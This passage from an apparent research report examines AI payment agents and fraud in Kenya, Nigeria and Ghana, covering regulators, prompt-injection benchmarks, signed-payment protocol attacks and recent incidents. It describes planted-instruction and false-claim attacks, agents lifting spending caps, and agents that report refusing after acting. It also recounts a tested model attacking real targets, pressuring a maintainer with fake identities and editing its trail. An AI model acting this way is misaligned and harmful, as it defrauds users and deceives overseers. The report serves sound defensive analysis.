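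The central bank already oversees Safaricom, so an agent run by the company itself is fairly unlikely to go unsupervised for eight years. An independent connector like the one Gabriel Mahia wrote is more like the lenders in 2014, because it is small, useful and not clearly any regulator's responsibility.

The slow licensing after 2022 is harder to interpret. The central bank granted ten licences out of 288 applications, which could mean that it had too few staff or that most applicants couldn't produce the documents. Either way, hundreds of lenders had applications pending long after the law changed, so measuring the delay only up to the date of the law would greatly understate it.

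### What reaches the regulator

A regulator can't stop a fault that nobody reports. NIBSS, the company that runs Nigeria's shared interbank payment system, collects the industry's fraud reports. Its chief executive, Premier Oiwoh, complained in 2026 that some institutions had reported no fraud, according to Anuforo. Failing to report fraud also makes it easier for a dishonest employee to move to another institution unnoticed.

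NIBSS figures put Nigerian losses from digital payment fraud at 25.85 billion naira in 2025, down 51% from 2024. The number of incidents fell by only 4%, from 70,111 to 67,518, so nearly all of the decline in losses came from a drop in the average loss per incident, from about 745,000 naira to 383,000. This could mean that there were fewer large thefts or that institutions stopped reporting them, though there is no direct evidence that reporting stopped.

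The Nigerian central bank now wants losses to fall by half every year, according to EconoTimes' *CBN Officials Urge Nigerian Banks to Limit AI-Agent Access* (2026). The target seems risky while reporting is incomplete, because an institution can appear closer to it by reporting less. Surveys of users or test payments would be a better check on progress.

NIBSS also runs a system through which banks and payment companies can raise disputes with each other, submit further arguments and ask for arbitration. Customers can't use it directly, so a victim has to persuade her bank to open a dispute and may not be able to see what happens next.

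Staff numbers and budgets are weak measures of whether a regulator could investigate an AI agent. A central bank can employ hundreds of people, none of whom know how to test a language model, and regulators in Kenya and South Africa don't seem to publish how many of their staff can. Penalties are easier to compare. Kenya's data protection commissioner can fine a company up to five million shillings or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Safaricom earns five million shillings in under ten minutes. South Africa's Information Regulator can impose fines of up to 10 million rand, and in 2023 it fined the justice department 5 million rand over a data breach.

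Fines this small can still matter to a small company. In September 2023 the Kenyan commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran two lending apps, nearly three million shillings for misusing people's contact details to chase debts. An order to stop processing data would hurt a large company much more than such a fine.

Regulators in the region have also acted against foreign technology companies, at varying speeds. In August 2023, Kenya suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, about a week after its public launch. A court did not order it to delete the scans until May 2025. In Nigeria, the consumer protection commission investigated WhatsApp's treatment of users' data for 38 months before fining Meta $220 million in 2024. The commission won the appeal.

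So regulators can reach a foreign developer, particularly one with local staff and revenue to lose. Kenya's data protection law applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in Kenya, while South Africa's generally applies to foreign companies only if they use equipment or other means inside the country. But both laws concern personal data, and neither gives the data regulator a general power to recall an AI agent because it pays the wrong people.

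Kenya's law also contains a right that looks well suited to AI, but the text of a law is little guide to its enforcement. Since 2019, people have had protection from decisions that software makes entirely on its own and that significantly affect them. The exceptions are broad and include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person consented to. A lender using an exception should still tell the borrower and reconsider if she asks. The government took a year to appoint the first commissioner, and the office took about three years to issue its first fine. There seem to be no published figures on how many borrowers have asked for a decision to be reconsidered, or how many lenders agreed.

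### Rules and warnings about AI in finance

On 18 November 2026, officials of the Central Bank of Nigeria urged banks to limit the access they give to AI agents. Rakiya Yusuf, who directs the central bank's payments supervision, said AI should never have more autonomy than an institution can safely manage, and called for human oversight, tighter identity controls and testing. EconoTimes reported the remarks from the newspaper BusinessDay and had not checked them against a recording.

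These remarks at a cybersecurity conference created no new duty, but they fit a concern Yusuf had raised in September. Ujah (2026), in *Nigeria*, reports her warning that a weakness at one payment company or technology supplier could spread quickly to others. The 2020 break-in at the Ugandan aggregator Pegasus was a small example.

Other Nigerian documents have more force, though they are about payments generally. According to Rapheal's *Instant payment operation guidance against fraud* (2026), the central bank has issued guidance on security and consumer protection in instant payments. EconoTimes' *Nigeria Payment Fraud Losses Fall 51%; CBN Sets Provider Security Rules* (2026) reports that it has also set payment-security duties for providers. An AI agent that works through a licensed provider would probably come under these rules whether or not they mention AI.

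The main international guidance comes from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The Board published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation in June 2026. The final version followed on 15 October, with additions on AI agents, documentation and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The guidance recommends twelve voluntary practices, four on how an institution governs AI and eight on managing particular uses. South Africa is a member of the Board, but Kenya and Nigeria are not.

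An AI agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make an error at any of them. In its consultation report, the Financial Stability Board considers it impractical for people to watch these decisions in real time as use grows, and suggests that some monitoring may need another AI system. It also warns that an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse. Customers may struggle to challenge a decision if nobody told them that AI was involved.

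DIGIT describes a case from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its own AI agents. Testers manipulated the agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before customers were at risk, but it had the staff and the motive to look. The Board allows smaller institutions to apply the practices more lightly, which makes sense for a small lender summarising documents but less so for a small payment company that lets software move customers' money.

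South Africa's financial regulators published a joint report on AI in November 2025, based on a survey of about 2,100 institutions. Roughly half of the banks and payment providers were using AI, compared with less than a tenth of lenders. The report showed regulators which kinds of institution use AI, but it imposed no AI-specific duties. Banks have binding standards on technology risk and cybersecurity, which would apply to much of what an AI agent does even though the regulators did not write them for agents.

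Kenya's AI bill can help customers only if parliament passes it and the president signs it. Even then, judging by the history of the data protection office, a new authority will probably need several years to hire staff and start enforcing the law. Until such a law exists, payment, consumer and data protection laws mainly govern AI agents on M-Pesa, and the central bank's willingness to use its existing powers matters more than the bill's contents.

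### Who can test an AI agent

Regulators can enforce these rules only if someone can find out how an AI agent behaves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. It looks at who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access it needed.

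In four of the twelve projects, outsiders controlled the resources needed to run and sustain the tests and led most of the design, while Africans contributed things like translations or medical scans. In five, African teams led the design but did not control those resources. In the other three, African teams led the design and had at least partial control of the resources. Only two projects reached what the researchers call high independence: a study of speech recognition by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one of sentiment analysis by South African universities.

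Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some of this pattern follows from their definitions, since they count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The twelve are also not a representative sample. The more informative result is that teams that led the design never had more than partial independence if someone else controlled the resources.

Kenya's AI Safety Institute is the only African member of an international network of such institutes. In the network's joint test of February 2025, it annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July 2025, for a test of AI agents, it wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which takes skills a payments regulator would want. Singapore and Britain led that test. Four other institutes contributed substantially to its design, and Kenya's is the only one of the four with no record of running any of the models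 itself.

The published reports don't mention any model runs by Kenya, but it may still have been able to do them, and the institutes may have agreed to divide the work this way. Canada, which is much richer, has no documented model runs in any of the exercises either. The Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power.

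A lack of computing power is probably not the main obstacle to testing payment agents. Sunbird's study used only about 20 hours on advanced graphics processors. A foreign-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, though the African hospitals only supplied images and did none of the analysis. Testers should need even less computing power of their own to check whether an app pays a fraudulent invoice, because the app's owner already runs the model.

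The regulator would mostly need test accounts, fake invoices and the authority to demand access before launch. Kenya's Capital Markets Authority already does something like this for investment products. According to Muraguri and colleagues, it has tested over 70 of them in its sandbox, a supervised trial that can end in approval, new rules or a refusal.

Language is a bigger problem for many kinds of test. In the July 2025 exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenyan evaluators couldn't safely leave the scoring to a model. Payment tests partly avoid this problem because the ledger shows whether the money reached the right account. A Kiswahili speaker would still have to write realistic scams and check what the agent told the customer afterwards.

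## How AI agents handle fraud in laboratory tests

Many laboratory tests of AI agents use prompt injection, or planted instructions. A 2025 international test, which included Kiswahili, produced some alarmingly low scores, but those scores are easy to misread. The best models now resist prompt injection far better than the models in that test did, though some cheap models are still easy to fool.

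### How a model mistakes data for instructions

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to pay this month's water bill of 1,240 shillings. At the bottom of the bill, the water company asks customers to round up to the nearest hundred to help pay for a borehole. A bookkeeper would pay 1,240, because the request comes from the water company and the owner hasn't agreed to it. An AI agent might follow the request and pay 1,300. Nobody has broken into anything and the money goes to the right business, but the owner loses 60 shillings. A criminal can exploit the same weakness by adding a line to a bill that changes who gets paid.

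Ordinary payment software wouldn't make this mistake, because it copies the amount from one field and ignores everything else on the bill. A language model receives the owner's request and the text of the bill as a single stream of words. Labels mark which words came from the user and which from a document, and developers train models to follow instructions only from the right sources. But the model has to read the bill to find the amount, so the developer can't just withhold the rest of the text.

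*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured which speaker a model internally associates with each piece of text. Models went largely by how the text sounds, and its label mattered less than one would hope. A command on a web page can hijack an agent because it is written the way a user would write it, even though it is labelled as part of a web page. The researchers also planted fake reasoning, which models mistook for their own. This worked 60% of the time against leading models that almost never complied without it. The degree of confusion, measured before the model wrote anything, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

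### The joint test of July 2025

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Kenya's AI Safety Institute helped to write. The test gave two unnamed models the same 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, including Kiswahili. Model A was the larger of the two and its developer keeps it private, while anyone can download Model B. Some tasks, including the ten that Kenya wrote, involved fraud, and the rest involved leaks of sensitive information. The tools were simulated, so an agent could "send" money without moving any. Human annotators scored what each agent did, and two other models scored it separately as automated judges.

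Model A passed about 46% of the tasks and Model B about 23%, averaged over the nine languages. The pass rate on fraud tasks was around 35%, about the same as on tasks about leaks. Because of how the tasks were scored, this doesn't show that fraudsters can fool an AI agent two times out of three.

| Kind of task | Tasks per language | What counted as a pass | Model A in Kiswahili | Model B in Kiswahili |
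| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User asks for help with fraud | 64 | Outright refusal | 39% | 19% |
| User asks for help obtaining or leaking private information | 29 | Outright refusal | 21% | 0% |
| Harmless request, with a planted instruction to commit fraud | 13 | Not acting on the planted instruction, without refusing the request | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless request, with a planted instruction to leak information | 25 | The same | 68% | 48% |
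| Harmless request that needs care with private information | 25 | Completing it safely, or asking for clarification | 72% | 28% |

In 64 of the 77 fraud tasks, the user was the criminal. These tasks measure whether an agent would help a fraudster, which matters because cheap help could lead to more scams. They provide almost no evidence about whether a customer's own agent would give her money away, which only the 13 tasks with planted instructions tested.

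An agent could also fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by trying to carry it out and being unable to work the tools. Such breakdowns affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, some of them because a simulated tool or a translation was faulty. Tasks that the annotators couldn't judge because of a technical failure still counted in the total, which lowered the pass rate.

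Other flaws made the agents look safer than they were. Some planted instructions were so unrealistic that the agent copied them as ordinary text. This counted as a pass, although a better-written attack might have worked. In at least seven English tasks, the agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation. It is less clear whether this made the agents look safer or less safe, since an agent may behave worse when it expects no consequences.

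Each score also comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so a gap of two percentage points between languages is only about three tasks. The organisers say they were mainly interested in how to test agents. They deliberately used a simple set-up with few safeguards, so the scores are for bare models, not a finished payment app.

The network's previous exercise tested chatbots in conversation, and even its lowest pass rate for any category was higher than the highest in this exercise. The models and tasks differed, but a gap this wide suggests that agents were considerably less safe than chatbots at the time.

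The annotators also found agents whose words didn't match their actions. In Korean, some agents warned against a harmful task and then did it, while others began a harmful action but refused it in their final message. The Hindi annotators saw agents complete a request and then report that they had refused. In a payment app, an agent could tell a customer that it had declined a suspicious payment when it had already sent the money.

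### The Kiswahili results

The two models' combined pass rate on Kiswahili tasks was 35%, close to the mean for all nine languages. Model A passed 51% of the tasks, slightly above its own average, and Model B passed 20%, slightly below its own.

The most striking Kiswahili result came from the test closest to payment fraud, in which 13 harmless requests concealed an instruction to commit fraud. Model A passed all 13 and Model B passed none. Taken at face value, this would mean that customers are safe from such fraud only with Model A.

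Model A's score of 13 out of 13 in Kiswahili probably shouldn't be taken at face value. Japan's annotators scored the same 13 tasks in English and Japanese, and neither model passed more than four in either language. Chance can't easily explain a jump from four to thirteen. Model A may really have been safer in Kiswahili, but it seems more likely that the annotators applied the rules differently, or that something in the translated tools stopped the attacks from working. Repeating the 13 tasks several times, with the same annotators scoring each language, would be quick and would settle this.

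The Kenyan team's other observations are more useful. Model A always replied in Kiswahili, while Model B did so only 74% of the time and often switched to English partway through. Model B was also more likely to help with impersonation and phishing. When it didn't help, it often asked for more information instead of refusing, which made its answers hard to score. Model A had lapses too, such as sharing patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

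### What language changed

English had a slightly higher pass rate than the other languages, at around 40%, but the advantage held only for Model A. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages.

That doesn't rule out a real effect in particular languages. The Korean team compared 239 matched pairs of results. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 of them, and the reverse happened in only 9. But in Japanese, both models did slightly better than in English on harmless requests that needed care. So a good score in English is weak evidence about Kiswahili, but there is also little reason to assume Kiswahili must be much worse.

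Language had a clearer effect on the automated judges. They disagreed with humans on roughly two in five tasks in Kiswahili, one of the three languages in which they were least reliable. One of the judges, Model D, officially supports only English. When it scored Model B's handling of fraud tasks in Kiswahili, it disagreed with the Kenyan annotators 53% of the time, no better than chance.

The automated judges were usually too lenient. In one case an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. A company that relied on automated scoring in Kiswahili would therefore probably overestimate how safe its agent was.

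### Prompt injection in current models

The best recent figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish on their tests of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, use nearly the same benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built it from attacks that people submitted to its public competitions. It contains about 1,800 attacks, some designed to trigger unauthorised payments. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

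| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

Most of the other leading models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts, so even expensive models differ widely. Anthropic has already replaced Fable 5.1 with a version released on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

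These figures measure resistance to a fixed list of known attacks. Anthropic warns that such lists can give a false sense of security, and its other tests support this warning. In one, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then let it make 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Extra screening of the text reaching the model cut the success rate to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

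This test deliberately favored the attacker and involved coding rather than payments. All the successful attacks were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's safety filters had redirected many of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted every attack. A payment company therefore has to test the whole product it plans to use, because the advertised model may not be the one that answers.

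The 2025 scores are now badly out of date as a guide to how well the strongest models resist prompt injection. In the joint test, neither model resisted more than four of the 13 planted fraud instructions in English. A single known attack now succeeds against Fable 5.1 about one time in a thousand, and OpenAI has retired some of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them. Models also seem better at refusing to help criminals. The model behind Fable 5.1 refused 86% of 112 harmful tasks on a computer, but those tasks covered things like surveillance and large-scale abuse, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 2025 fraud results.

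The Kiswahili figures are much harder to update. Neither system card breaks down its prompt injection results by language, and Anthropic notes that its model's output quality varies between languages. The 2025 results may also still roughly describe small, cheap models, which a company handling payments of a few hundred shillings has an obvious reason to use.

### Tests with payment protocols

Some of the cheap models handle fraud badly in laboratory tests. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. It records each purchase in three digitally signed documents covering what the user wanted, what is in the cart and how they will pay. The signatures prove that nobody changed the documents after signing, but not that the agent made a sensible choice beforehand.

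Debi and colleagues showed this in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), but their evidence was thin because they ran only ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes. Louck, Dvir and Stulman ran a much larger test on Google's sample software in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026). They used the software's inexpensive default models, Gemini Flash-Lite, and hid three kinds of text in product descriptions.

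The first kind told the agent to look up another customer's payment details, and worked in 90% of trials. The second told it to alter the cart, for example by changing a price or redirecting the payment, and worked in 56%. The third made a false claim about the products, such as that the cheaper one was no longer available, but gave no instruction. The agent then recommended the more expensive product 73% of the time. The 73% figure is for the newer of the two Flash-Lite models. The older one was fooled only 23% of the time, so upgrading made this problem worse.

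These rates come from the final round, after the researchers had refined the wording of their attacks, so they don't predict what an average dishonest seller would achieve. The software was also a sample, not a working shop. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, couldn't find a complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built their own. They too concluded that the signatures don't cover messages and tools that shape a purchase before the user authorises it.

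The third attack, which uses false claims, is probably the most important one for mobile money. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in a document, but it can't ignore the facts stated there, because it needs them to do its job. All seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested accepted false claims at least some of the time. One of the two models from other companies did so only 1.2% of the time, so training can evidently help, but buyers can't easily tell which models have this resistance.

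On M-Pesa, the equivalent would be a message that a supplier's Till number has changed. This is a statement, not a command, and it is sometimes true. An agent can only find out whether it is by checking it against something the sender doesn't control.

Louck and colleagues also tried a defence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Simple checks, such as whether the price in the cart matches the price on display, blocked the first two attacks without stopping any legitimate purchases. Such checks couldn't detect the false claims, so the most the software could do was ask the user to confirm the more expensive choice.

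Spending limits help only if the agent can't change them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine out of ten leading models bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). This figure counts models, not attempts, so it can't be compared with the success rates above. But it suggests that the payment company's computers should enforce scoped authority, where the agent can't alter it.

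### Mistakes without a criminal

Agents also make unwanted payments when there is no attacker. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or contacts, though every task could be completed safely. It counted unauthorised transactions with and without a written policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
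| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The newest model did far better than the others without the policy, but all four were fairly close with it. So for a company with an older or cheaper model, clear instructions about when to ask may achieve most of what an upgrade would. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so 4% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary payments go wrong. The policy still relies on the model to identify when it should ask, whereas M-Pesa's PIN prompt appears regardless of the model's output.

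The safety institutes of Singapore and Korea studied a related problem, agents that mishandle private data during routine work. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Baek, Noh and colleagues tested three agents on 12 tasks, including refund requests and booking and paying for flights. None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe on every task. They often completed the task but looked up information they didn't need or sent information to the wrong person.

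Baek and colleagues scored correctness and safety separately, which fixes one of the main problems with the 2025 exercise. They also recorded how often an agent failed before it reached the risky step. Without this count, an agent that can't work out how to send an email would look safe because it never sends one to the wrong person.

### Why a low failure rate may not be low enough

If each of *n* independent attempts has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

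| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A criminal who can try a thousand times therefore has a better than even chance of beating an agent that resists 99.9% of attacks.

The formula overstates the risk because real attempts aren't fully independent. It predicts that Claude Opus 5's 0.4% success rate per attack attempt should become 5.8% after 15 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 4.8%. The gap was much larger for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, which by the formula makes success nearly certain within 25 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. An average rate mixes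 situations in which the agent is easily fooled with others in which it almost never is, and retrying helps much less in the second kind.

Repeated attempts on one customer also carry some risk for the criminal, since she or the payment company may notice a stream of odd invoices. If he can get access to the same model, he can avoid this risk by trying different wordings in private until one works, and only then sending it to anyone. This costs very little. Louck and colleagues ran 1,440 scenarios on each of eight models for a total of $7.35, less than a tenth of a cent per run.

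A fraudster can also send one message to many customers' AI agents. If 100,000 agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, he can expect about 100 payments, or 200,000 shillings at 2,000 shillings each.

People fall for scams too, so an agent should be compared with a customer handling her own payments. In the 2025 Kenyan survey, about one in five of the people fraudsters targeted lost money within a year. If each of them faced 20 attempts, a number invented for illustration, about 1.1% of attempts would succeed. An agent that gave in to 0.1% of attempts would do much better than that, and one that gave in to half would do far worse. But fraudsters can still phone the customer herself, so the agent's failures would add to her own.

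Agents that run on the same model also tend to share its weaknesses. A message that fools one agent will probably fool many others with the same model and set-up, whereas a trick that fools one person may well not fool her neighbour. The average of 100 payments could therefore be misleading, because most of the criminal's messages might earn him nothing and then one might get thousands of agents to pay him on the same day.

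## Harm already caused by AI agents and AI-assisted criminals

In June 2026 ChatGPT was sending some British shoppers to fake shops, and in July a model under test tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Criminals have also used AI agents to steal card records from payment companies. No customer's own agent paid a criminal in any of these cases, but the incidents give some idea of how long real failures last and who finds them.

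| Incident | Who noticed | How long it lasted | What victims got back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake shops in ChatGPT's answers, June 2026 | A scam-checking service | Unknown, probably under five months | No published figure |
| Attacks by a model under test, July 2026 | The tester's own security team | About three days | No known loss |
| Theft of over 600,000 card records, reported September 2026 | A security company | Five days, by one account | No published figure |
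| Theft of 737,793 card numbers, November 2026 | Another security company | Up to nine days | No published figure |
| Attacks on Ghana's payment system, November 2026 | Customers who couldn't use their banks' services | At least six days | No published figure |

### Fake shops in ChatGPT's answers

The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The clothing chain Next bought it, and Russell & Bromley's website disappeared. RUSI describes how criminals then set up copies of the site to catch people still looking for it. In June the scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. ChatGPT listed products with prices and links, and some of the links led to fake shops, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*. Ask Silver also found copies of the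 website of Dunelm, a home furnishings chain.

Russell & Bromley had no genuine site, which probably made the copies easier to find. But Dunelm was still trading, so this can't be the whole explanation. A convincing copy of a shop deceives by making a false claim about who is selling, so it needs no hidden instructions. Simple software checks failed to catch this kind of deception in the tests of Google's payment protocol.

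AI recommendations brought hundreds of visitors a day to fake shops that took payment for goods that never arrived, according to National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. Most visitors presumably didn't buy anything, and there seems to be no public count of those who did. In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, a journalist describes a similar fraud, in which she paid a fake version of a swimwear company's shop. OpenAI replied that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results and had acted against those it had identified.

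OpenAI also removed the fake Russell & Bromley and Dunelm shops from its search index after hearing about them, according to ftw.pi.tv's *Fake sites infiltrate ChatGPT*. This protects later shoppers but doesn't refund anyone who had already paid. Someone who paid by card may be able to have her bank reverse the payment. An M-Pesa customer who paid a fake shop would have to hope that the money was still in the recipient's account.

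These shoppers still decided for themselves whether to pay. An AI agent with standing permission to pay would remove the shopper's last chance to notice a strange web address, although many people evidently miss it anyway.

### A model that attacked strangers during a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests what leading models could do for a malicious user. In July 2026 it asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

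AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which normally block hacking. The public can't use the models in this form, so the rate of ten runs in 122 doesn't show how often an ordinary payment agent would misbehave. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve by legitimate means. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went outside the permitted scope in runs with correct instructions.

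In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July and lasted about three days. AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert came from general security software, which detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have taken much longer to find out.

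Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the safeguards were off and that Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs. The safeguards would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. It's less clear that they would help with payments, because splitting a bill to get under a spending limit doesn't look like hacking.

AISI's researchers later replayed the incident in simulated copies of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other developers' models. A payment company therefore shouldn't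 assume that an agent will stay within its limits because it can describe them correctly.

### Two card thefts with similar headlines

One criminal used AI agents to steal 600,000 credit card records, according to *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that the company Gambit Security investigated the theft. The criminal used Claude and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM, and paid about $25 to scan each target. *One Operator, 1,951 Prompts, 600,000 Card Records* (Whitehead, 2026), a commentary on the case, puts the number of prompts at 1,951. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports more than 100 attacks and 27 compromised organisations.

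If each attack involved one scan, 100 attacks would have cost $2,500, or less than half a cent per stolen record. The prompt count implies at most 20 instructions per attack, so a person was still giving directions, but the agents did most of the work between instructions. The prompt count and the five days Whitehead says it all took are the least certain of these numbers.

A second theft, reported under very similar headlines, came to light on 30 November. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises an investigation by another security company, SOCRadar. Between 17 and 25 November, one operator used an AI hacking tool called Strix against 26 payment and affiliate companies. SOCRadar has medium confidence that agents from a second tool stole the cards. They came from three payment companies, one in Spain, one in Britain and one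 that served Russian customers. *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) covers the same investigation.

The thief could use far fewer cards than were stolen. Only 400,250 had not expired, and 184,965 came with the security code that many online shops require. SOCRadar notified the victims and had not seen the cards on sale. Banks can also cancel and replace stolen cards, whereas customers can't easily replace a leaked phone number or national ID number.

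The cost of $3 per target is probably the most worrying figure for mobile money. The companies that lost the cards do much the same job as Pegasus, the Ugandan aggregator that intruders broke into in 2020. A small African aggregator might once have escaped attention because it wasn't worth a week of a skilled hacker's time, but that protection largely disappears if an attempt costs $3.

### The attacks on Ghana's payment system

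On 27 November 2026, customers of four Ghanaian banks reported problems with mobile banking and with the text menus that work on basic phones. A day later, Johnson Asiama, governor of the Bank of Ghana, blamed "agent swarm" attacks, in which many AI agents work together. *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026), published in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, gives this timeline.

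Some instant transfers in Ghana, both between banks and between bank accounts and mobile money, were still offline on 2 December, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026). These channels normally carry about 91 billion cedis ($7.7 billion) a month. Mobile money itself kept working, but the central bank cut daily limits on accounts and wallets and set limits on cash agents for the first time. Customers therefore lost some access to payment services even if nobody took their money.

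On 3 December Elhanan Owureku Asare, who heads the central bank's fintech work, said some regulated firms had reported over 200,000 attempts to access their systems in a single day. The New Statesman's headline, *Ghanaian banks report 200,000 daily cyberattack attempts* (2026), presents this as a daily figure for banks. It isn't clear whether 200,000 was the total or the number at each firm.

Asare doesn't seem to have said what counts as an attempt. In a security log, it can be one wrong password or one automated request that a firewall blocks. A single laptop could easily generate 200,000 of these a day, which is just over two per second. The figure therefore isn't a count of attackers, successful breaches or customers who lost money. It also doesn't show an increase, because there is no number for a normal day to compare it with.

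A count of blocked requests may also miss the most dangerous intrusions. GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) explains that agent swarms can use valid credentials and ordinary administrative tools to blend in with normal work. The count would leave out an intruder who logs in with an employee's password.

There is little public evidence that AI was involved. Saqib Nasir, who runs a payment company, said that people deploy "thousands of agents at a time", but Ghana MMA's *Thousands of AI agents are constantly trying to breach financial systems* (2026) reports no evidence beyond his word. A minister told parliament that the government knew who was responsible but named no one. The November card theft makes an AI-assisted attack plausible, but ordinary automated tools can disrupt banks too.

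The central bank said it had no indication that the attackers had compromised customers' deposits, while an opposition politician said individuals had reported losses. Asare insisted that institutions must absorb any losses and asked affected customers to contact the central bank. Most fraud victims are promised much less, but this promise only helps customers who notice the loss and can show they didn't make the payment.

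The loss of 209.7 million cedis (about $18 million) that some coverage mentions alongside the attack is the total for all cyber incidents from January to September, before the attack. Losses in all of 2025 were 22.5 million cedis, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026), but the number of incidents rose only from 4,604 to 4,938. The average loss per incident therefore rose from about 4,900 cedis to 42,500. A few very large thefts or better recording of losses could explain this increase.

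### How incidents come to light

Most of these incidents became public because somebody with time and expertise went looking, or because the criminal was careless. SOCRadar found the November card theft on a server its operator had left open to the internet. Gambit found a lone hacker who had attacked the Mexican government through his conversations with Claude, which were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Gambit also used an exposed server to find a ransomware gang that had used an AI coding agent against ten organisations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Criminals who secure their servers are presumably missing from this record. Security companies also sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to publicise large numbers.

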